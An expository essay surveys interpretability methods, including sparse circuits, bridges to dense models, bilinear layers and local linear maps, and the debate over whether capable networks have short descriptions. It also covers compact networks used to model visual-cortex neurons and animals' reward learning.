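The clearest circuit closes quotation marks. In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to end with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit works like this:

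1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head looks for earlier tokens where the first neuron was active, and so attends mainly to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value from the opening mark to the current token.
4. A positive value raises the score of a double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

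The complete circuit has nine connections, few enough for a person to follow even though the attention step makes it nonlinear by picking out one token among many. The circuit did the task almost perfectly with the rest of the model frozen, and the model failed when the researchers removed only the circuit.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above the cutoff for a nested list. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, so the circuit correctly closes two. The same two brackets among 40 tokens give 0.05, so it closes only one. As a more demanding test of this explanation, the researchers predicted that the whole model would fail on long nested lists. It did, as did ordinary models of similar ability.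 A surrogate model fitted to short lists would have given no reason to expect these failures.

These three circuits are favourable examples, chosen because they looked simple. The researchers spent about a day interpreting each and could only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. Even the parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses nine, and some of those parts also respond to other things in ordinary code.

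### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Much of the extra computation is due to hardware, because machine learning chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks. The researchers consider these models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

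In a model of fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions. But the researchers could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a difficulty in November 2026.

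A model with ten million weights is not small, however simple its circuits are. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many of the remaining weights a person could understand one at a time. They set a single weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A good rule should undo most of the damage there, and restoring the weight everywhere else should undo very little. These are the shares of nonzero weights in the MLP layers whose rules reliably passed on new text:

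| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights still have no reliable short rule for when they matter. The rules that do exist don't describe what a weight contributes.

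### Circuits that the model does not use

Even in a sparse model, the small circuit is a kind of translation, because the search algorithm has removed everything else. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated OpenAI's work with small models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the ordinary one, as OpenAI had reported, and the circuits looked easy to interpret. Drori then checked whether the circuits matched how the models worked.

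One check used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to continue a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. The algorithm had produced the nonsense behaviour, which the model had no reason to learn, by switching off the right parts.

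Another check used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model got 81% of sentences right when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the circuits did rely on it, and they failed on these sentences.

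Drori blames the search algorithm and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori also set the discarded parts to zero, whereas OpenAI froze them at their average values. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that the circuit for choosing a pronoun would have had about 100 nodes. One commenter proposed a stricter search in which an opponent may switch discarded parts back on to make the circuit fail. The bracket circuit is more convincing than most because a prediction based on it held in the full model.

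### Bridges to an existing model

Nobody will run a leading model at 100 times the cost, so the OpenAI researchers want to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, whose weights are nearly all nonzero, and connect the two with a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's internal state at that point into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

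The encoders and decoders are trained to predict one model's state from the other's. Training also uses hybrid runs, in which the computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. A hybrid run's output should match the dense model's output wherever the crossing happens.

In one test, the researchers changed a sparse model's channel for quotation-mark type from double to single. They sent this change across a bridge into a four-layer dense model, and the dense model's probability of closing the quotation with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In a second test, they tried to make the dense model treat "return True" like "while True", which must be followed by a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

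The same objection applies here, because the readable circuit belongs to the sparse model and the question is about the dense one. The bridges narrow the gap, because the two models have to agree before every layer. But the models could still get from one state to the next by different steps, and the bridge itself could perform some of the computation. The quotation mark test shows that the dense model responds to a certain change in its state, but not that it finds the opening mark with one neuron and records its type with another. To show that, researchers would have to use the sparse circuit to predict what happens when they ablate parts of the dense model. OpenAI calls its results preliminary and proposes building bridged models only for narrow but important subjects such as deception.

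In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), extracting sparse circuits from existing models is one of two ways forward, the other being cheaper training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, extract them without training a second model. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices:

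W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few places and writes to a few others. Anyone can compare AB with W directly, so it is much clearer how the translation relates to the original. Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their units matched the original as well as a transcoder's did and gave circuits with fewer connections. Fitting the units took less than 1% of the data.

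Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 caused small errors to accumulate. Retraining the nonzero values in the replacements to predict text corrected this. But that training rewards good predictions rather than matching GPT-2, so it undoes some of the agreement with GPT-2 that the method had achieved.

### Multiplication instead of cutoffs

In a ReLU network, every unit can switch on or off, so a formula that holds in one region fails in the next. A bilinear layer has no switches. It computes

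D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

where x is the input, L, R and D are matrices of weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so that (1, 2, 3) ⊙ (1, 2, 3) = (1, 4, 9). The layer is linear in each copy of x if the other stays fixed. With both copies changing together, doubling x multiplies the output by four, so the layer does not have the simple proportionality of a linear model. However, its output is always a weighted sum of products of two inputs, and the same formula holds everywhere.

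This lets researchers analyse the weights with ordinary linear algebra. For any chosen output, they can collect the weights on all the pairs of inputs in a table Q and rewrite the output as a sum of squares:

output = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each v is a pattern called an eigenvector. Its eigenvalue, λ, determines whether the pattern raises or lowers the output and how strongly. The patterns do not interact, so a person can study them one at a time.

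The smallest useful example is a unit that multiplies two inputs, x1 and x2. Its output can also be written as

x1 × x2 = ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)²

| x1 | x2 | First square | Second square | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Either input alone activates both patterns equally, and their effects cancel. Only the two inputs together produce an output, so two patterns are enough to compute "x1 and x2".

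### Digits read from the weights

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) trained small image classifiers with one bilinear layer on the MNIST digits. The best were about 98% accurate. One of the models has 512 eigenvectors for each digit, but only a small fraction have eigenvalues far from zero, and keeping just a handful of the eigenvectors reduced accuracy by 0.01%.

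The main patterns make sense when displayed as images. The two strongest for the digit 5 respond to its horizontal top stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to its lower part. One pattern that counts against a 5 is an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal line. Each pattern has a weight for every pixel, which is far too many to use by hand, but people can take in a picture much faster than a list of numbers.

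Unlike Frosst and Hinton's decision tree, these patterns come from the classifier's own weights, and together they reproduce the layer exactly, so the objection about understanding only a substitute does not apply. Pearce and colleagues also used the patterns in ways that would have failed if the patterns were misleading. They used them to find that classifiers trained without added noise relied on stray pixels near the edge of the image. They then built faint masks from the weights alone, and adding these masks to images caused many more mistakes than adding scrambled versions.

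In a test with a known answer, a bilinear classifier was trained to determine whether an image resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its negative. The decomposition gave one pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.19, while the next largest eigenvalue in magnitude was −0.04. The strong pattern matched the target image and was enough to do the task.

### Bilinear language models

Pearce and colleagues also found a small circuit in a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. One of the model's features becomes active on words such as "not" and makes positive words like "good" more likely when the preceding text would otherwise lead to something negative. It requires both a negation and a negative sentiment, so it works much like the multiplying unit above. Its two main eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66, and activities computed from the two corresponding patterns alone had a correlation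 of 0.66 with the real ones.

Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit. Across three language models, two patterns approximated most features fairly well, but only on text where the feature was active. The method also requires its user to specify which outputs to analyze. For a digit classifier, these are the ten digits. Inside a language model, Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, so part of the explanation again depends on a separately trained network.

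Bilinear models are far more efficient than sparse ones. The researcher Logan Riggs trained several language models with about 500 million parameters and made both the MLP layers and the attention bilinear in some of them. Changing only the MLP layers made almost no difference. Models with bilinear attention as well needed about 4% more data to predict text as well as a standard model. They also had about 10% more parameters, so the comparison was not quite even. Riggs's smaller bilinear models had done much worse. Riggs estimates that bilinear models are somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than standard ones.

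Near-linearity has not made these models easy to understand. Riggs wrote in 2026 that even a bilinear model the size of the smallest GPT-2 could not yet be interpreted, and that reverse-engineering one language task remained very hard despite the mathematical advantages.

One reason may be the number of products involved. A model of that size has a residual stream of 768 numbers, which can form 295,296 different pairs. Feeding one bilinear layer into another gives about 14.6 billion products of four numbers for each output, and every further layer doubles the number of factors in each product. Researchers can compare two such models without writing out all the products, but to understand what a model does, they still have to find the few that matter. Linear algebra makes this search easier within one layer, but most of what a language model does involves many layers.

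### A linear map for a single prompt

An ordinary language model can be written as a linear map for a single prompt. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, runs the model once and freezes every nonlinear factor at its value from that run. These factors include the attention weights and the normalisation divisors, which researchers also freeze when they trace transcoder features through a prompt. This leaves one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's output, with a relative error of about one in a million.

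In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, or about 9.4 million numbers. A prompt of 320 tokens, with one matrix for each token, would need about three billion numbers, roughly as many as the model has parameters. Lipton's large linear models are already too big for anyone to keep in mind, and these matrices are a far more extreme case.

The matrices also do not work for other prompts. For example, if we write f(x) = x² as x × x and freeze the first factor at 3, we get 3x, which is exactly right at x = 3 but gives 12 instead of 16 at x = 4. The frozen version is wrong even about small changes around x = 3, because its slope is 3 while the slope of x² there is 6. It therefore cannot be used to predict how the output changes when an input changes, which is what makes linear models worth having.

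An exact match is weak evidence of an explanation, since for any nonzero input and any output, infinitely many matrices turn one into the other. Golden's matrices are more informative than an arbitrary matrix because they come from the model's own weights. A few patterns account for most of what each one does, and some of these correspond to recognisable words. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", they include "bridge", "Marin" and the predicted word, "most". Golden also took a matrix from the prompt "The Golden Gate" and used it to steer a model that was completing "Here is a painting of the", and the model went on to describe the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrices evidently contain usable information about the subject of a prompt. But what the model attends to and which neurons activate are already fixed in them, and how the model determines these is a large part of what needs explaining.

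### Does a short description exist?

All these methods assume that there is a fairly simple description to find. Lillicrap and Kording doubt this for any network with broad abilities. They contrast tic-tac-toe and its three rules with Go. People have written instructional books about Go for centuries, yet any short list of rules leaves out most of what a strong player knows. A system that can play Go, recognise objects and do much else should be even harder to compress.

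Their reason is that such a system gets most of its information from the world, which is full of arbitrary detail. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns carry them and that a famous song is about red ones. These facts can't be derived from a general principle. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, but each neuron may be different. The curve detectors fit this argument well, since Olah could describe 50,000 parameters with a short rule only because so many were rotated copies.

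The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq takes the opposite view in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), a public debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie. He argues that a polynomial with 175 billion coefficients fitted to internet text will fail on anything new because it is only a lookup table. GPT-3 has the same number of parameters but works on new text, so he concludes that it must contain an algorithm with a shorter description than its weights, although that description may not be in terms of neurons.

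The argument starts from networks that have more parameters than training examples. If such a network works on new data, learning theory implies that its description is shorter than the data, and so shorter than the weights. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, more than the model has parameters, and later models were trained on many times more tokens than they have parameters. For these models, a description could be shorter than the training data and still longer than the weights.

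Bushnaq's second argument avoids this problem. Many different settings of a network's parameters compute the same function, and each direction in which the parameters can move without changing the function makes the network simpler, as if it had one fewer parameter. For inputs between 0 and 5, the output of the 13-parameter network depends on only three numbers, a weight for each input and a constant. Its parameters can therefore move in ten directions without changing the output, which is why the short formula 2x1 − x2 exists. A large language model surely has many such directions, but the argument doesn't establish how many. Even if only one in 1,000 of GPT-3's parameters counted, there would still be 175 million of them.

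Bushnaq argues that a network's stored facts are a database, which is easy to understand however long it is, and that the difficult part is the program that decides what to look up. OpenAI's sparse models contain an example of such a database, a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token according to the current one. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but it can be explained in one sentence. Lillicrap and Kording's argument shows that a capable network must contain a lot of information, but it leaves open whether the machinery that uses this information is complicated.

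Segerie objects that a network's knowledge may not be neatly separable from its machinery. Strong chess players memorise how to play many endgames, and a network's supposed general rules could be thousands of such special cases. Bushnaq replies that networks also play well in positions they have never seen, so they can't consist of stored cases alone. That is true, but it doesn't show how much of a network consists of general rules.

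A short description might not help anyway. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Its training program and the random numbers used in training determine every weight in the final network, so the program and a seed for generating those numbers would be a short and complete description of a strong Go player, despite what Lillicrap and Kording say about Go. Yet nobody could learn from reading it why the network prefers one move to another. Bushnaq therefore needs a short description that people can use without repeating the training.

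Bushnaq would count a language model as understood when someone can write a comparable program by hand, without training a network. Lillicrap and Kording, on the other side of the debate, likewise say that a useful description would let people write code for a powerful network directly. Nobody has done this for a broadly capable model. In 2023 Bushnaq thought that researchers had probably got the algorithm right in only one network, which adds numbers on a clock face, and later work has disputed even that account. Lillicrap and Kording allow that understanding a large trained network may eventually be possible, though perhaps only for minds more capable than ours.

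Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. This is, roughly, the conjecture that people can understand the explanations inside neural networks. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the conjecture is true. That is a good reason to state the assumption openly, but it doesn't support the assumption itself, since the field might fail.

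The principle is easier to defend than the claim that short descriptions exist, because people can understand something long if they can take it one part at a time. No one remembers the whole source code of a web browser, but programmers can find the part that handles printing and change it. The quotation mark circuit shows that a language model can contain such parts, at least if its training forces it to keep them separate. The OpenAI researchers acknowledge that, for more capable models, complex tasks may "fundamentally defy simple description".

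## Small networks as models of neurons and choices

Neuroscientists cannot read a brain's parameters directly, so they often train a deep network to predict how neurons respond, and then study the network. The network serves as a translation of the brain, but critics complain that this only replaces "one black box with another".

### One black box for another

In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson illustrates the complaint with an example from hearing. Suppose researchers want to know what a group of neurons picks up from a sound. They can write one model that uses only timing, another that uses only frequency and a third that combines the two, and see which best predicts the recordings. This gives them an answer because they built each model around one possible answer. A network trained to classify natural sounds may predict the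 recordings better than all three, but nobody knows what its learned features stand for, so the researchers would understand neither the network nor the neurons.

Crook and Kästner attribute the complaint to Chirimuuta, to Leek and colleagues, and to Thompson, although Thompson reports it without endorsing it. Chirimuuta compares a simple 1986 formula for estimating arm movements from motor cortex activity with a more accurate recurrent network from 2012. Chirimuuta argues that the network's equations, even if written out by hand, would have too many nonlinear terms for a scientist to grasp. Some people who build such networks share the worry, including the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley, who says in WBHM's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* that researchers understand AI systems poorly, "much like our own brain".

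Crook and Kästner reply that scientists want to understand the brain, and that a model they only half understand may help them do that more than one they understand completely. On their account, people understand something to the extent that they can roughly predict it, answer many questions about it and say how to change it. They imagine a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two of them, and he can run it perfectly in his head. Alice's model adds up all five, with weights of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 (the last weight is invented here to complete the example), but she always forgets the fifth factor. If Alice's model is correct and every factor is 10, the behaviour measures 27, Alice predicts 26 and Bob predicts 20. If the third factor, which Bob's model omits, rises to 20, the behaviour rises to 34 and Alice's prediction to 33, while Bob still predicts 20.

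Alice clearly knows more about the behaviour than Bob does, but Crook and Kästner stipulate that her five inputs approximate the system's five factors. Researchers who fit a deep network to recordings do not know whether its parts correspond to anything in the brain, and the critics doubt that they do. The example does show that a model can be useful without being simple, provided someone has already established the correspondence.

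### From a monkey's visual cortex to 12,000 parameters

A network small enough to read would at least remove one of the two black boxes. *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4* (Abbasi-Asl and Yu, 2020) proposed compressing networks for this purpose, because the usual ones contain hundreds of filters (small grids of weights). *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2023) compressed models of V4 neurons much further. V4 is an area midway along the brain's visual pathway, and its neurons respond to edges, curves, textures and colours.

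Their translation has two steps. They first showed three macaques about 78,000 images over 44 sessions, recording roughly 50 neurons per session, and trained a large network to predict how strongly each neuron would fire. This network has 60 million parameters. It passes each image through the early and middle layers of ResNet50, an existing object-recognition network, and then through 25 smaller networks whose predictions it averages.

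In the second step, they ran 12 million photographs through the large network and trained a five-layer network on its predictions for a single neuron. They then removed the filters that contributed little and retrained what was left. They did this separately for 219 neurons from sessions held out of the large network's training. A typical compact model has 164 filters and about 12,000 parameters. The large network has about 150,000 filters and 5,000 times as many parameters.

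The researchers scored each model by the share of the variation in a neuron's responses that it predicted, after correcting for differences in the neuron's responses to repeated showings of the same image. The median score was 0.60 for the large network and 0.55 for the compact models. A standard method, which predicts the responses as a weighted sum of ResNet50's features, scored 0.45. When the researchers trained the small five-layer network directly on the recordings, it scored only 0.11, because it fitted the noise in the responses to about 2,000 images. They therefore needed the large network to find the small ones, although it was too big to serve as an explanation itself.

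Each compact model covers only one neuron. All 219 together have about 2.6 million parameters, still about 23 times fewer than the large network. The filters in the first three layers are similar across models, while the later layers have far fewer filters and differ much more. When the researchers made all the models share their first three layers, ten filters per layer were enough to outperform the standard method, and the improvement levelled off at around 50 filters per layer. *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks for two other visual areas, V1 and the inferior temporal cortex, also compress well.

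### How one compact model detects dots

Cowley and colleagues analyzed one compact model that responds most strongly to small dots. They expected to find dot-shaped filters but found none. They switched off filters in the third layer, one after another, and measured whether the model still distinguished dots of different sizes. They could remove about 40 of the layer's 54 filters with little effect. Of the rest, six mattered most. Four respond to the curved corners of a dot, and two suppress the model's response when there are long, prominent edges.

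The model adds up the outputs of these filters at each position in the image and applies a ReLU to each total. Invented numbers show why the size of the dot matters:

| Dot | Output of the four corner filters | Suppression | Highest total at any position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.2 each, all at one position | 0 | 0.8 |
| Small | 1 each, all at one position | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Large | 1 each, at four different positions | 1 | 0 |

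A tiny dot hardly activates the corner filters. A small dot activates all four at the same place, so their outputs add up. The corners of a large dot are too far apart to activate all four at the same place, and its long edges also trigger the suppression.

This account answers the objection that the substitute is as opaque as the original. Nobody could run 12,000 parameters by hand, but a person can follow the six filters that contribute most and predict the effect of removing one. The account explains only why the model responds most strongly to dots of a certain size, though. The model also responds more strongly to about three dots than to one, and the researchers traced this to its last layers, where no single filter was responsible.

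Which filters remain also depends on how the researchers did the pruning. They started from the last layer, and the typical model kept 164 filters. When they started from the first layer instead, it kept 264, though most were still in the early layers. Conclusions about the overall shape of the models are therefore safer than conclusions about any one filter.

### Tests in later recording sessions

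To test the compact models on real neurons, Cowley and colleagues used them to choose or create images, which they showed to two of the monkeys in later sessions. The electrodes can shift between sessions, and the team could not be sure of finding the same neurons again, so they paired each neuron with the compact model that best predicted its responses to other images.

| Images chosen with the compact model | Average change in the neurons' responses |
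|---|---|
| The photographs, out of 500,000, with the highest predicted response | 137% above ordinary photographs |
| Artificial images designed for the highest response | 153% above ordinary photographs |
| Photographs altered slightly to raise the response | 84% above the unaltered versions |
| Photographs altered slightly to lower the response | 33% below the unaltered versions |
| Photographs with the most important patches blurred | 46% below the unblurred versions |

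Blurring randomly chosen patches lowered the response by only 4%. The slightly altered photographs are the most impressive result, because nearly all small changes to a photograph would have no effect on a given neuron.

The models were much worse at predicting the size of the responses. They predicted that the artificial images would produce, on average, over 100 more spikes per second than the best photographs, but the neurons fired about equally to both. For the artificial images, the models' predictions were much less accurate than guessing the average response every time. A compact model can evidently identify images that excite a neuron even when those images are far from its training data, but its predictions of the firing rate are unreliable there.

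The researchers also checked that V4 contains dot detectors. They picked five compact models that resembled dot detectors and found the five neurons that matched them best. All five neurons preferred dots of a certain size and fired strongly at the photographs chosen for them, although one did not respond to its artificial images. The six-filter model was not among these five because its neuron belonged to a different monkey. The recordings confirm that such neurons exist, but nobody has tested whether they detect dots by combining corners and suppressing long edges.

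### A strategy read from one number

Psychologists and neuroscientists usually write short formulas by hand to describe how animals learn from rewards. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) uses a network to find the formula instead. A recurrent network carries its state from one step to the next, so earlier trials can affect later outputs. The networks often had only one to four units. Across eight datasets from six tasks, the researchers trained each network to predict the next choice of a single animal or person.

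In one task, two monkeys repeatedly chose between options A and B. One option gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and after 30 to 50 trials these probabilities swapped without warning. The state of a one-unit network in this task can be expressed as one number, the logarithm of the odds that the monkey will choose A. Zero means no preference, and 3.6 means a 97% chance of choosing A.

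The researchers plotted how much this number changed after each trial against its value before the trial, with a separate curve for each of the four possible outcomes (A or B, rewarded or not). Where a curve crosses zero, that outcome leaves the preference unchanged, so the preference can settle there if the same outcome keeps repeating.

Two textbook strategies give very different plots. A reward learner moves its preference part of the way towards whatever it was just rewarded for, and back towards zero after no reward. A Bayesian learner works out which option is probably the better one, so it treats a failure of A exactly like a success of B. In this invented example, the reward learner closes a quarter of the gap each time, and the Bayesian learner ignores the small chance that the options have just swapped:

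| Outcome | Learner | Change from −3.6 | Change from 0 | Change from 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rewarded | Reward learner | +1.9 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| A rewarded | Bayesian | +0.5 | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| A not rewarded | Reward learner | +0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| A not rewarded | Bayesian | −0.2 | −1.6 | −0.5 |

When the preference is −3.6, a surprising reward for A changes the reward learner's preference a lot and the Bayesian learner's only a little, because the Bayesian learner already assigns a probability near 1 to B being better. After no reward, the reward learner's curve crosses zero where the preference is zero, while the Bayesian learner's curve stays below zero throughout.

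The network fitted to one monkey's choices looked more like the reward learner. Surprising rewards caused large changes, and unrewarded trials pulled the preference towards zero. But its plot had features that neither strategy predicts. The reward learner's lines are straight, because it always closes the same fraction of the gap. The monkey's network had curved lines, so the speed of learning depended on how strong the preference already was. Its two resting points were also at unequal distances from zero, because rewards for A led to a stronger preference than rewards for B.

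### How well tiny networks predict

Ji-An and colleagues compared their networks with more than 30 existing models on trials held out of training. In the animal tasks, a network with a given number of units always predicted better than every existing model that keeps track of the same number of quantities, though the researchers acknowledge that some of the improvements were modest. Two units were best for the monkeys and four for mice in a more complicated task, and larger networks predicted no better. For people, the best networks had 5 to 20 units, but their tasks also offered more options.

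These networks have few units, but a network with only one or two units still has 40 to 80 parameters, whereas the existing models have between two and ten. People can read a one-unit network because its entire memory of past trials is a single number, which can be plotted on one axis. Its readability does not come from having few parameters or from linearity, both of which the defenders of translation asked for.

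The extra parameters also require more data. A network needed 500 to 3,000 trials from one animal before it beat the existing models. To reduce this number, the researchers trained a large network on all the animals and then trained a tiny one to imitate its predictions for a single animal, much as Cowley and colleagues did for single neurons. With this method, 350 trials were enough for one mouse.

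The tiny networks also led to better short formulas. In a two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices, each unit roughly tracked the value of one option. Existing models assume that forgotten values fade towards zero. In the network, when a choice went unrewarded, its value instead drifted towards the value of the other option. If A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.4, drifting halfway to B lowers A to 0.6 after one failure, whereas fading halfway to zero would lower it to 0.4. The researchers added this rule to an ordinary reward-learning formula with only a few parameters. The new formula predicted the monkey's choices better than formulas with ordinary forgetting, and nearly as well as the network.

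This is good evidence that the rule describes the monkey's behaviour rather than a quirk of the network. The researchers also generated artificial choices from known formulas and trained tiny networks on them. The networks predicted these choices as well as the true formulas did, and the best network had as many units as the true formula had quantities to track.

The same kind of plot can correct an explanation of an artificial network. Other researchers had studied larger networks trained to earn rewards in a task where each choice usually leads to a particular second stage. They had concluded, partly from how often these networks repeated their choices, that the networks planned ahead using a model of the task. Ji-An and colleagues trained a network of this kind, plotted its preferences and found that they changed much as a Bayesian learner's would. Small deviations remained because the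 network's preference after a trial also depended slightly on its earlier history.

### From the model to the brain

Thompson takes from the philosopher Henk de Regt a distinction between understanding a theory, which means being able to use it, and understanding a phenomenon, which requires an adequate explanation of it. A person can therefore understand a false theory. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, applies a similar distinction to deep networks. People may fail to understand the network itself, or they may fail to understand how it relates to the brain. Compression helps only with understanding the network, not its relation to the brain. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence about that relation "link uncertainty".

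A high score does not supply that evidence. Thompson points out that when statisticians say a model "explains" 55% of the variation in a neuron's responses, they are only measuring how well it predicts them. Colaço and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which features of a model they attribute to the brain. For example, a model may detect edges by subtracting a wide blur of the image from a narrow one, but the claim that brain cells do the same subtraction needs its own evidence. Nobody expects a network to have as many units as the brain has neurons, so a difference in number is not an objection to the model.

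Thompson describes a strict standard for such evidence, which some philosophers of neuroscience defend. The quantities in a model must correspond to identifiable parts of the brain's mechanism, and the causal relations between them to how those parts affect one another. The dot detector does not yet meet either requirement. To show that it does, researchers would have to find neurons that respond to corners and to long edges, trace their connections to a dot-detecting neuron in V4, and then interfere with them. If the account is right, silencing the long-edge neurons should make the V4 neuron respond more strongly to large dots. With the invented numbers, the total for a large dot would rise from 0 to 1. Cowley and colleagues propose tracing and interference experiments of this kind.

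Researchers have directly tested the common suggestion that successive layers of an object-recognition network correspond to successive areas of the visual system. According to Colaço and colleagues, Sexton and Love (2022) fed recorded brain activity into such a network to see whether it could still classify images. It could do so only when the activity went into a late layer, even if the activity came from early visual areas. This is evidence against matching layers to areas in order, however well each layer predicts activity in its area.

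The evidence needed also depends on what people want to explain. Someone who wants to know how a monkey's choices depend on its past rewards can accept the rule about drifting values, because it predicts choices that the researchers had not used for fitting. The rule does not show that any neuron stores a drifting value. Two animals could make the same choices with different brain mechanisms, just as networks with identical answers can add numbers in different ways. To support a claim about the brain, researchers would need to find neural activity that follows the network's state from trial to trial and show that changing this activity changes the choices as the network predicts. Ji-An and colleagues suggest predicting neural activity as future work.

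Thompson describes the view, held by some philosophers, that psychologists can explain an ability by breaking it down into simpler ones, without saying which parts of the brain carry them out. Critics call such an account a sketch, since it shows how the brain might do something but not how it actually does it. The disagreement matters little for predicting choices, but a doctor who wants to use a drug to change how a patient learns from rewards needs to know what the drug would act on.

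Crook and Kästner propose a procedure for using a network to study the brain. Researchers train a network on a task that animals perform, compare its behaviour with the animals', work out how it functions, turn the result into a hypothesis about the brain, and test that hypothesis with ordinary neuroscience. They cite the curve detectors in InceptionV1 as proof that it is possible to work out how a network functions, though the hand-written circuit was only a partial replacement. They also note that Willeke and colleagues (2023) found V4 neurons whose preferred images strikingly resemble those of units in InceptionV1, and suggested using the network to predict how V4 neurons respond to boundaries between colours.

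This reasonably answers the complaint about black boxes, but it relies on the final step. A smaller network cannot replace that step because, as Thompson argues, the true explanation of a brain process may be complicated, and preferring simple models can lead researchers away from it. Cowley and colleagues were surprised that so few early filters were enough, since hundreds or thousands of neurons in earlier visual areas presumably respond to the same part of an image. Their compact models show that a small circuit could produce the recorded responses, but the brain may use a much larger one.
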